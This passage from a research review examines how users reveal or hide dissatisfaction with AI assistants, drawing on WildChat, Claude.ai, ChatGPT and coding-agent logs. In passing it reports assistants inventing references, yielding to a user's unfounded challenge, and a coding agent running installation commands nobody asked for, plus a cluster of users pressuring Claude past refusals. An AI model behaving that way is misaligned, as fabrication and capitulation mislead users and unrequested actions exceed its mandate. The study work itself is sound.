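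In one real conversation, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the assistant said Baltimore. When asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and it said Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The models gave this conversation two of these labels, confidence trap and contradiction unravel. But the user may have noticed the failure, because their questions read as if they were leading the assistant to it.

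### What the 79% is made of

The overall figure of 79% invisible failures is largely a result of how short the conversations are. In 63% of the transcripts, the user sent only one message, so there was no later one in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible, so at least 58% of all failures must have come from one-message conversations to bring the overall figure to 79%. The 50% figure is still high, and it is the better estimate of how often people who keep talking let a failure pass.

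The boundary between visible and invisible failures is also blurry. The tagging rules list repeated rephrasing as an explicit correction but reiterating a request as an implicit one, and the final model has to classify which signals are overt. The death spiral fits poorly in a list of invisible failures, since the user keeps correcting the assistant.

The walkaway is the weakest archetype. The annotating model looks for an unmet goal, an incomplete final answer, no further message from the user and no natural closing. The last two signs are almost no evidence of failure, because every finished conversation has a last message and most people don't say goodbye. The label therefore depends on whether the model is right that the answer fell short. The abandonment tag also covers transcripts that appear to break off in the middle of a reply, which may be a technical fault. A better test would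 be to check how many walkaways led to a restart of the kind that Shaikh and colleagues found, since those would be much stronger evidence of failure.

A single popular prompt may also have inflated the number of failures. A later study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. It found 4,335 variations on one viral recipe for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, all from before October 2024, which made up about a quarter of the sample for those months. The models of the time seem to have handled the recipe badly, often producing prompts that didn't match what the user had specified. The 100,000 earlier conversations come from much the same period and probably contain many copies of it. After these variations and one other family of prompts were removed, 33% of the conversations in the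 later sample had failures, compared with 63% in the earlier one. Newer models probably explain part of the drop too.

### Can an outsider tell?

Only the user knows whether an answer served their goal, and other people and models are poor at guessing what users think. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 people had rated each of the assistant's answers from 1 to 5. When a language model was asked in five different ways to predict the ratings, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving the model notes on how the same person had rated earlier answers raised this to 0.36. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges tried to predict which parts of a personalised research report its reader would like, and did no better than always guessing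 the more common answer. Human judges also struggle. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people chose which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.19).

The user's next message gives only limited help in detecting dissatisfaction. On the self-labelled dialogues in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% at identifying messages that followed a disappointing answer, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. Its score fell to 19.9% when it was also shown the disappointing answer. One user marked a list of ten more unusual uses for a brick as dissatisfying, yet replied "5 more", as a satisfied user might. Conversely, a Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme but did not mark its answer as dissatisfying.

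These results are less damaging to Potts and Sudhof because they are mostly trying to measure whether the task succeeded, and a user can be satisfied with a failure. *GAUGE* (2026) studied conversations between agents and simulated users, where the researchers could check the outcome. Three people rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were. Of those they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. An outside judge may well know better than the user whether a fact is wrong or code is broken. But to detect a silent mismatch, the judge has to guess the user's goal, and the poor results on satisfaction are a reason to doubt those guesses.

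### Errors that nobody notices

The confidence trap has the best support from other research, which shows that people miss errors in fluent answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged an assistant's answers about scholarly papers. The assistant often invented parts of otherwise valid references, and the experts rarely noticed. One expert noticed because the assistant had got that expert's own name wrong. When the researchers gave the experts a checklist of error types, inventions became one of the errors they found most often. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and better written.

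Users can't report errors they haven't noticed. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants were unsure whether made-up information from an AI had ever affected them. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". People may also reward an assistant for hiding its limits. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were slightly less satisfied overall with an assistant that declined to answer some questions and explained why than with one that never declined.

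Visible failures stand out more in software development than in any other common use of WildChat. A programmer can run the code and paste the error back into the chat. Someone who asked for a short story or a diet plan has no such test, so a low rate of complaints in those areas is weak evidence that the answers were good.

### Would newer models change this?

Potts and Sudhof made a test set called Future-2K, which replaces the original answers with answers from three frontier models of 2026. Failure rates fell substantially, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the mix of archetypes looked similar.

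The fall in failures is informative, although it relies on a model's judgement of what failed. The result about visibility is not informative, because each Future-2K conversation has only one request and one new answer, which no user ever read, so nearly every failure has to be invisible. The dataset also can't show whether patterns that need several turns, like the death spiral, have become rarer. Real users might notice fewer errors in better-written answers, or they might complain more because they expect more, and only new conversations could show which.

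In a separate check, Potts and Sudhof asked Claude Opus 4.6 why 1,038 of the WildChat conversations had failed. It attributed only 7% of the failures mainly to a lack of ability. In 79%, it found that the assistant had answered when it could have raised an ambiguity or asked for missing information. It also predicted that 94% of the problems would probably persist in a much more capable model, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop in failures in Future-2K.

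Some of Opus's verdicts are also debatable. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for whoever was running the first meeting of a staff learning group. Opus faulted the assistant for not asking about grade level and subject. But the request was for a "K–12 teacher", which covers every grade, so the teacher may have wanted generic directions. The assistant did exceed the word limit, which is clearly a failure.

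### Why skilled users seem to fail more

If users often don't mention failures, the people who complain most may be getting the most from the assistant. Potts and Sudhof tested this on their later sample, leaving out the Midjourney prompts and 1,654 messages that seem to come from an automated group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each of the remaining 20,969 conversations for "fluency" (how skilfully the user worked with the assistant) on a four-level scale inspired by Anthropic's AI Fluency Index. It also rated task difficulty from 1 to 5.

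The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Multiplying these percentages gives shares of all conversations, which are easier to compare but may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Outcome | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
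| No failure found | 76% | 36% |
| Visible failure | 3% | 38% |
| Mixed | 1% | 12% |
| Invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

Most of the difference is in failures that the user pointed out. Fluent users had somewhat fewer conversations with only invisible failures (14%, compared with 21%), but slightly more when conversations with both kinds of failure are included (26%, compared with 21%). So the data don't show that fluent users leave fewer failures unmentioned overall.

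More complaints can still go with better results, partly because of how the study defines success. A conversation counts as a success only if the models detect no sign of failure anywhere in it. Rosa's conversation would count as a failure because she had to correct the assistant, even though it ended with "Perfect" and a plan she could use. If a less persistent visitor had taken the first plan and struggled up the hills, that conversation would count as an invisible failure, or as a success if the models didn't detect the problem. Fluent users' conversations were also the most strongly associated with partial recovery, which is consistent with complaints getting problems fixed.

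Fluent users also attempted harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 against 1.5. In the raw figures, the most fluent users' odds of avoiding failure in a conversation are about 5.6 times lower than the least fluent users'. Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model that adjusts for difficulty, number of turns and subject area. By the model's estimates, the gap in difficulty explains a factor of about 2.3. The rest would follow if the fluent users' conversations were around five turns longer, since each extra turn lowers the odds further. With difficulty and number of turns held constant, the most fluent users have about 40% better odds of avoiding failure than the least fluent.

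That reversal is fragile because it depends on holding conversation length constant. Fluent users write more turns because they refine and correct, but a bad answer makes anyone write more turns. Controlling for length therefore removes some of what the study was meant to measure, and could create or hide a benefit of fluency. Potts and Sudhof also say that fluent users succeed more at complex tasks, but the chart they cite shows only that fluent users' successful tasks were harder on average. That would be true of anyone who mostly brings hard tasks, whatever their success rate.

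Fluent users' failures are more visible, and difficulty can't explain this because failures on harder tasks are less visible. In a second model, covering only the failures, each extra point of difficulty lowered the odds that a failure was visible by more than a third. Students' accounts in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggest why: they catch obvious errors in familiar material but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. At equal difficulty and length, the odds that a failure was visible were about eight times as high at the highest fluency level as at the lowest.

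The labels could produce much of that. Sonnet 4.5 judged fluency from the same transcripts that the failure annotators read. Refining an answer over several turns raised the rating, and passively accepting one was the strongest single sign of low fluency. A user who objects to a bad answer therefore looks fluent and makes the failure visible with the same message. The overlap also affects the failure rates, because someone who gets a perfect answer to their first request has no reason to refine or question it, and can easily end up in the low-fluency group with no failures. Rating each person's fluency from their other conversations would help separate the two measures. A trial that randomly assigned some users to training in pushing back would be even more convincing.

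## Conversations analysed inside the companies that run the assistants

The public collections are ageing, and their users are not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's. WildChat users' tasks are most similar to those of Copilot's heaviest users.

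The companies hold newer and larger logs, but outsiders can't normally study them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got partial access for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. The Stanford group wrote questions, Anthropic had Claude answer them about 249,834 conversations, and the group received only totals and short summaries. The conversations took place on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, between April 25 and May 9, 2026. They came from free and paid personal accounts and exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude works as an agent.

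### From conversations to totals

The tool behind the study is Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Researchers write a set of questions, called *facets*, and Claude answers them for each conversation. Some facets have a fixed list of answers or a numerical scale, and the tool counts those answers. Claude answers others in a sentence, such as one describing how the user responded to a problem. The tool converts these sentences into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, groups similar ones into clusters, and has Claude write a name and description for each cluster. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A facet can also have a screener, a yes-or-no question that determines whether the facet applies to a conversation.

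Shao and colleagues received the size and description of each cluster, plus tables that cross one facet with another. From these they could tell how often each response to a problem coincided with a good outcome, but not whether that held among tasks with similar stakes, which would have required crossing three facets.

The researchers did little testing of the labels. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched. Because they tuned the instructions on those same ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about one in four.

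Next, they ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread over the available categories:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answers and $K$ is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly across the categories. The facet for whether a problem led anywhere useful scored 0.75. But labels assigned at random would score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that the labels are right.

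Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, where nobody could read the originals to catch the mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic had checked the tool's accuracy only on facets about a conversation's topic, not on facets that judge behaviour or emotion. It advises researchers to use fixed answers to estimate how common something is, and open-ended clusters only for illustration. By that advice, the Stanford study's overall rate of friction is more reliable than its breakdowns of the causes of friction and users' responses, which come from open-ended clusters.

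Anthropic could review the study for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say in its conclusions. However, it paid for the runs and decided what data to release.

### How people set out a task

Shao and colleagues rated how people frame requests on three scales. The main text gives the scales as 1 to 5, but the instructions given to Claude run to 6. On specificity, where 1 is a vague goal and 6 is a precise one with criteria for success, the mean was 2.74 and the most common score was 2. On breaking work into steps, 41% of conversations got the lowest score, which means the user asked for the entire output at once. The mean was 2.46, which implies that the other conversations averaged about 3.5, between asking for work in two phases and asking for it in three or four.

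The third scale rates how gradually users supply context. A score of 1 means the user gives all the context in the first message, and 6 means the user is still adding requirements late in a long conversation. Rosa would get about 5, because she adds "relaxed" in her second message, objects to the climb in her fifth and asks about a lift in her sixth.

The researchers sorted tasks into four tiers of stakes to see whether people take more care when more depends on the answer. "Ephemeral" tasks are private and easily undone, such as personal notes, while "high-stakes" tasks include legal filings and contracts. In 34% of conversations, there was no task to rate. Of the rest, 56% fell into the top two tiers, or about 37% of all conversations.

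Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones. Their scores were 1.21 times as high for specificity and 1.20 times as high for decomposition into steps, but only 1.08 times as high for gradual context. The difference in length is hard to compare with the differences in scores, because length can double while a score on a six-point scale often can't. Still, longer conversations give people more chances to add requirements, and the gradual context score was only slightly higher, so most of the extra turns probably contain something else, such as questions about the answer or changes to it.

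### What follow-up messages contain

In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied English writing sessions in which the user sent at least two messages, 250,000 from Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. They used GPT-4o to sort every message after the original request into types. The most common were restating or elaborating on the request, asking a question about the output, asking for more outputs, and asking for changes to the style or content. Each of these appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions. Explicit praise, explicit complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1% to 5%.

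In writing tasks, people mostly steer by asking for the next piece of text. One user who sold handmade shoes asked for a subject line for a sales email, got one, and then asked for ten others. It is unclear from the request whether the first was bad. Mysore and colleagues found that people who wanted catchy text were especially likely to ask for more outputs, apparently to collect ideas. People writing scripts also asked for more, to build a long text in stages.

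When people added content, it was overwhelmingly information that only they were likely to have, such as their own experience for cover letters and personal stories for speeches. An assistant can't infer these details from the request, so it has to ask for them, find them in earlier chats, or leave a gap for the user to fill.

Mysore and colleagues also looked for types of follow-up that tend to occur together, using principal component analysis, a method that summarises many measurements with a few combined ones. Seven patterns explained 80% to 85% of the variation. This is only a modest simplification, because there were just ten types to start with, and seven unrelated types of equal weight would already explain 70%. Most of the patterns correspond to a single type. People seldom combined several kinds of steering in one session, perhaps because a session had only two follow-ups on average.

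### What people do with an answer

Shao and colleagues classified each Claude conversation by how the user mainly treated the output. "Adapt", substantially reworking the output to fit one's own needs, was the most common category in every tier, rising from 46% of ephemeral tasks to 60% of consequential ones, then falling to 52% of high-stakes ones. Direct use without changes fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. "Critique", where the user criticises the output and asks for specific changes, peaked at 18% on operational tasks, the second-lowest tier. Users rejected the output in 1% to 2% of conversations.

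The researchers conclude that people transform and question output more than they copy it, but their examples make this less clear. In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for a comic video about "the NK", gets jokes about North Korea, and explains that NK stands for the Night King, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The researchers label this "adapt", although the user is correcting a misunderstanding. When another user asks for a particular meme, gets a different one and says which one he meant, they label it "critique". Some of what they count as adaptation must therefore be users correcting misunderstandings.

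In the example for the label "direct use", the assistant writes a story and the conversation ends. It is unclear whether the user used the story or disliked it and left.

The "understand" label, for users who ask for explanations without changing anything, rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones. Shao and colleagues first take this as a sign that people scrutinise output most closely when they have most to lose. In their conclusion, they worry that it reflects weaker oversight, since adaptation and critique decline. The totals fit both readings, because a user who asks what a contract clause means may go on to challenge the clause or sign the contract.

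Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to check 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user refined the work over several exchanges instead of accepting the first response. That figure is high partly because the sample contains only substantive conversations with several exchanges.

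Users openly expressed doubt much less often. According to Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index*, they pointed out missing context in 20.3% of conversations, questioned the assistant's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%. Users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning, which works out to about 18% of them and 3% of the rest. Anthropic doesn't adjust for conversation length, and longer conversations give users more opportunities to do any of the things it measures.

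In the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced code, a document or another finished item, people gave more direction and expressed less doubt. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points) or check facts (by 3.7 points). Polished work may discourage questions, but people may also check it in ways the chat log doesn't record, such as running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

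### Where friction comes from

*Friction* is any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal. Claude found friction in 49.7% of the conversations in the Stanford study. The definition covers wrong answers, misunderstandings and clarification loops, in which one side has to ask what the other means. An assistant that asks Rosa whether she can manage hills might therefore add to the count, even if the question saves her from getting a plan she can't use.

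| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Both sides: a vague request, then a wrong guess about what it meant | 42.0% |
| The assistant, mainly limits on what it can do (28.5%) and invented information (8.3%) | 38.6% |
| The user, nearly always a vague request (18.8%) | 19.4% |

Underspecified requests contribute to the friction in the first and last rows. Those two rows account for 60.8% of the conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations.

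The instructions may have shaped this result. The question about causes gave "underspecified prompt" as an example of a problem on the user's side and "hallucination" as one on Claude's side. The instructions for naming clusters suggested "User underspecification", "AI hallucination", "Mutual misalignment" and "AI capability limit", and the results fall under much the same headings.

Assigning responsibility also requires a view of what the assistant should have done. If Rosa asks for three days in Lisbon and gets an exhausting plan, one annotator could say she left out her needs, and another that the assistant should have asked about them. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 explain failures in WildChat, it mostly blamed the assistant for not asking. The Stanford breakdown is good evidence that incomplete requests and wrong guesses often occur together, but weaker evidence about who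 is at fault.

Shao and colleagues also had Claude judge whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, learning or a better result. They argue that productive friction is concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine work, such as debugging software or developing a brand. The topics with high rates of both friction and productive friction made up 33.0% of all topics but contained 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks. That difference is modest and could arise simply because those topics are larger than average.

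### How people try to recover

For each conversation with friction, Claude described what the user did next. The researchers then sorted clusters of these descriptions by hand, using categories from Shaikh and colleagues, and marked each cluster as active or passive. Users took an active approach in 78.7% of cases. They repaired the problem directly in 49.7% (coincidentally also the overall rate of friction) and reformulated their request in 22.3%. They restarted in only 0.8%, but this figure excludes people who started over in a new chat, as most probably would.

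The label "active" covers some questionable behaviour, including a cluster of users who pressure Claude to get past a refusal, for example by claiming urgency or authority. That cluster may be incomplete, because Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

The examples in this table are invented, and the outcomes are those that Shao and colleagues report.

| Move | Example | Outcome |
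|---|---|---|
| Challenging the reasoning | "Why is a hilltop walk relaxing?" | 81.5% productive |
| Asking for something simpler | "Just give me one sight a day." | 80.3% productive |
| Correcting a factual error | "The museum shuts on Mondays." | 76.8% productive |
| All attempts to disambiguate | "Do you mean the tram or the lift?" | 67.1% productive |
| All repairs | "I meant the climb." | 61.8% productive |
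| Rewording the request | "Three easy days in Lisbon" | 19.8% unproductive |
| Trying again after an image was removed | "Here's the map described in words." | 40.4% unproductive |

The last two rows give the share that ended badly. Not all of the rest were productive, because some outcomes were mixed. Shao and colleagues find that reformulations end badly more often than other moves, perhaps because a reworded request often adds no information about what was wrong, so the assistant may repeat its mistake.

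These rates don't show which move works best, because people choose their moves to suit the problem. A user can correct a fact only if they already know the right answer, and supplying it leaves the assistant little to do. Someone whose image the system removed may fail however they word the request. People who challenge the reasoning probably know more about the subject and might have got a good result with any approach.

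The outcome label adds another difficulty because Claude judged it from the transcript, and an exchange can look productive when the assistant gives in to a challenge, even if the challenge was wrong. In a WildChat conversation that Shao and colleagues reprint to illustrate a different label, the assistant guesses that a recording used an ARP Odyssey synthesiser. The user says it sounded more like a Minimoog. The assistant replies that the user may be right and concludes that it was probably one or the other. A reader could call that progress, though neither has established which instrument it was.

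People also find it hard to judge whether an assistant has completed a user's task. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two people judged the same conversations and agreed on 62% of them, with a kappa of only 0.25. GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other.

### Leaving the fix to the assistant

Shao and colleagues label one group of users as passive, and this group matters most for indirect feedback. After a problem, these users gave terse commands, expressed vague dissatisfaction, simplified their prompt or chose a "no preference" option. They offered little criticism, or sent the same request again and expected Claude to correct itself. Rosa's "Day two still isn't right" is typical, since she asks the assistant to do better without saying how.

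People responded passively in at most 21.3% of conversations with friction, or about a tenth of all conversations. This includes people who dropped the subject, so the share who left Claude to fix the problem is smaller.

But vague complaints are probably more common than the size of the group suggests, because the tool puts each conversation into only one cluster of responses. Rosa complains vaguely in her fourth message and explains the problem in her fifth, so Claude would most likely describe her as correcting a misunderstanding. Her vague complaint would not be counted, and the good outcome would be attributed to her explanation. The passive cluster would then mostly contain people who never explained the problem, which would make vague complaints look less effective than they are.

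The cluster also seems to mix several distinct behaviours, which Anthropic warns can happen with small clusters. Someone who chooses "no preference" has answered a question, and someone who accepts a proposed solution has given explicit validation. Resending a prompt is close to reformulation, which the researchers count as active.

By Clark and Brennan's account, a short complaint can be a sensible way to save effort, so "passive" need not mean lazy. Some users also can't be more specific. A person who doesn't know contract law may sense that a letter sounds wrong without being able to say which sentence is at fault. A few words are enough if the assistant guesses correctly, but after a wrong guess, as with Rosa's museum, the user has to write again and may also have lost something they liked. The Stanford totals don't show how often Claude guessed correctly.

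Brevity alone is a poor sign that something is wrong, since most terse messages are not complaints. Claude rated the user's tone as "blunt" in 81.5% of conversations, meaning that users made bare requests without softening them or acknowledging its answers. It rated 5.6% as polite and only 0.9% as rude.

Shao and colleagues suggest teaching people to recover better and building assistants that correct their own errors better. Teaching people may be difficult. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that their habits hardly changed. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10% over their time on the service, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large and were there from the start. The study didn't measure how people respond to problems, but its results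 give little reason to expect that people who complain vaguely will become precise through practice alone.

### Satisfaction read from the next message

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's researchers (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) ran automated classifiers over a representative sample of consumer conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the number analysed as 1.5 million. To estimate whether people liked ChatGPT's answers, the researchers used one classifier to label an exchange good or bad according to the sentiment of the user's next message.

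Earlier work supports using the user's next message to detect satisfaction, within limits. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that detected satisfaction with about 75% accuracy from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%. On data from a deployed chatbot, where users didn't have to comment on bad replies, the gain was much smaller, from 65 to 71 on a different accuracy score. The next message is most informative when users have to say what they think of a reply, which ChatGPT doesn't require.

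By mid-2025, positive follow-ups to ChatGPT were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to the summary in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). In public chat logs, negative feedback is more common. Shi and colleagues found more than three times as many dissatisfied messages as satisfied ones in WildChat, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that praise made up less than a tenth of feedback. ChatGPT had improved by 2025, and its ordinary users may be easier to please, but much of the gap could come from how a good exchange is defined. The labelling rules in *Reading Between the Lines*, for instance, count both open thanks and a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction.

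Human annotators hardly agreed when they judged interaction quality. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the paper checked its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and that the annotators' kappa for this judgement was 0.13. The classifier may still pick up broad differences between kinds of use, because random errors partly cancel out in a large sample. In a passage quoted by National Review, Chatterji and colleagues say that requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in users' direct ratings. Because the two measures are separate, their agreement is better evidence than the classifier's scores alone.

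Conversations about self-expression had the highest ratio of good to bad exchanges, at seven to one, while technical help and multimedia had among the lowest, at about two to one. ChatGPT may be worse at technical work, but people also notice errors there more easily than they notice bad advice. Someone who thanks the assistant for poor advice counts as satisfied, and the ratio leaves out anyone who closes the window without replying.

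## Logs of work with coding agents

Rosa's chat about Lisbon doesn't show whether she followed the plan or threw it away. Researchers can often tell whether someone kept the work of a *coding agent*, an assistant that edits a project's files and runs commands on a computer, because developers save changes to a project's history in steps called *commits*. With both the conversation and this history, a researcher can compare what a developer said about the agent's code with what the developer kept.

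Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected both in *SWE-chat*. As of September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages, from 589 users and over 700 projects. The developers had installed Entire.io's logging tool and agreed to publish their logs. They are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

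### What counts as pushback

*Pushback* is a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work, or reports a failure in it. The typical messages below come from the labelling instructions, and the cases come from real sessions.

| Kind | Typical message | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "you changed the wrong file" | The user points out a data field that the agent overlooked |
| Rejection | "undo that" | The user reverts work the agent has committed and asks for a different approach |
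| Failure report | "I get a 404 now" | The agent announces a fix, and the user sends a screenshot of the feature still broken |

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent mid-task on another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent asked for clarification on about 3% of turns. In one interruption, a user had asked for a change to a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Users also often interrupt just before the agent carries out a plan it has finished, when objecting wastes the least work.

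A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the messages and correctly separated pushback from other messages in 79 of 100 hand-labelled cases. If nearly all of its mistakes were messages wrongly labelled as pushback, the true rate of pushback would be closer to 25% than 46%.

The model may also miss polite objections, because its instructions classify "why did you use a list here?" as an ordinary question. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a small case study of people using agents to speed up low-level code, found 19 corrections among 162 human messages, and 12 of the 19 were phrased as questions.

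### Whether pushback means failure

Despite the pushback, 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their transcripts. When two people rated 100 sessions, 88 had an average score of at least 50.

A score of 50 is a low threshold, since sessions with meaningful progress but a significant part missing or a known defect are meant to score 50 to 69. But the model was also instructed to lower the score if the user had to fight the agent, so pushback should have reduced scores. Most sessions still passed, which suggests that much of the pushback was followed by a usable result.

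However, the worst sessions are probably missing, because a developer who abandons the agent's output entirely never commits the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions ended this way and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

Like the complaint labels used on chat logs, SWE-chat's corrections include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", and context that the user hadn't yet supplied. For example, a developer's first mention that a customer's files use commas as decimal points can count as pushback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a narrower definition that leaves out information the agent could not have had. SWE-chat treats "change the button color to blue" as routine, so its pushback rate includes only some of the step-by-step changes users make to a task.

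Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two groups of tasks, one of which was work on the visible parts of websites and apps. People often can't say how a page should look until they see a version they dislike, so the high rate could mean they were working out their requirements from drafts. Agents may also be worse at judging how a page looks.

Logs from code editors contain more of this gradual specification. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside an editor. The messages came from 899 developers who had committed their chat histories to public projects. GPT-5 mini gave each message one or more labels.

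| What the message does | Opening messages | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something new | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Supplies information | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Sets rules for how the assistant should behave | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Redirects output that runs but misses the intent | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Says to carry on | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Overall, 24.8% of messages adjusted existing code, while 5.9% asked for something new. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify a task gradually instead of describing it fully at the start. The ratio is weak evidence for this, because someone can request a feature once, describe it well, and still adjust it many times. The content of the messages is stronger evidence. Some developers were correcting a misreading, but others had changed their minds or changed another part of the system, which no first request could have covered.

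About 24.0% of the editor messages reported a failure and 7.2% redirected the assistant. At most 31% therefore resembled pushback, well below SWE-chat's 46%. Some of the reported failures may not have been the assistant's fault.

A third of these messages had 50 characters or fewer, such as "Nope, still gray." Tang and colleagues describe terse complaints as low-effort probes that save the developer from diagnosing the fault if the assistant finds it. Only 2.7% of messages confirmed that something had worked.

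### Three types of user

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved:

- An *expert nitpicker* keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out.
- A *vague requester* gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent.
- A *mind changer* changes the goal partway through. One user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it entirely.

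Expert nitpickers were the most common type. They accounted for 36.7% of sessions even in what Baumann and colleagues call *vibe coding*, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Mind changers made up 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. So most corrections probably concern how to carry out a goal that hasn't changed.

The classifier matched the human labels in only 69 of 100 cases, and it was instructed to favour "expert nitpicker" over "other" when a user makes specific technical demands. The types also describe sessions better than they describe people. Each user's most common type matched about three quarters of their sessions on average.

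A user's goal can stay the same throughout a task without revealing when they thought of the details. A developer who writes "use the helper function we already have" may have wanted that from the start or thought of it only after reading the draft. An agent could perhaps have inferred the preference from the existing code if the developer already had it, but would have had a harder time if the developer hadn't formed it yet.

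### What reaches a commit

To measure what users kept, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agent made, tracked which lines it had written, and compared them with the commit. This gives two measures:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}$$

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines left after its own rewriting}}$$

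If an agent writes 120 lines, replaces 20 of them itself, and the user commits 75, its efficiency is 62.5% (75 of 120) and its survival rate is 75% (75 of the remaining 100). Across SWE-chat, efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Users deleted or left out most of the lines that didn't reach a commit. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

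A commit is stronger evidence of acceptance than silence in a chat, because the user has done something with the work. It is still implicit acceptance in this report's terms, though. The developer may have read every line or only run the program once. A deleted line isn't necessarily a sign of failure, since an agent can write a temporary test that is useful during development but doesn't belong in the finished project.

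The share of agent-written code that users keep is hard to interpret. In vibe coding sessions, users kept 65.0% of the code the agent wrote, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both the user and the agent wrote code. Baumann and colleagues say the share may be higher because the agent's work was better or because users checked it less. They also ran an automatic security scanner on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when both contributed and 0.12 when people wrote all the committed code.

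These figures support the explanation that users checked less, although projects differ in risk and one scanner rule produced a third of the findings. Vibe coders still pushed back about as often as other users. They may have been reacting to what the program did without reading its code.

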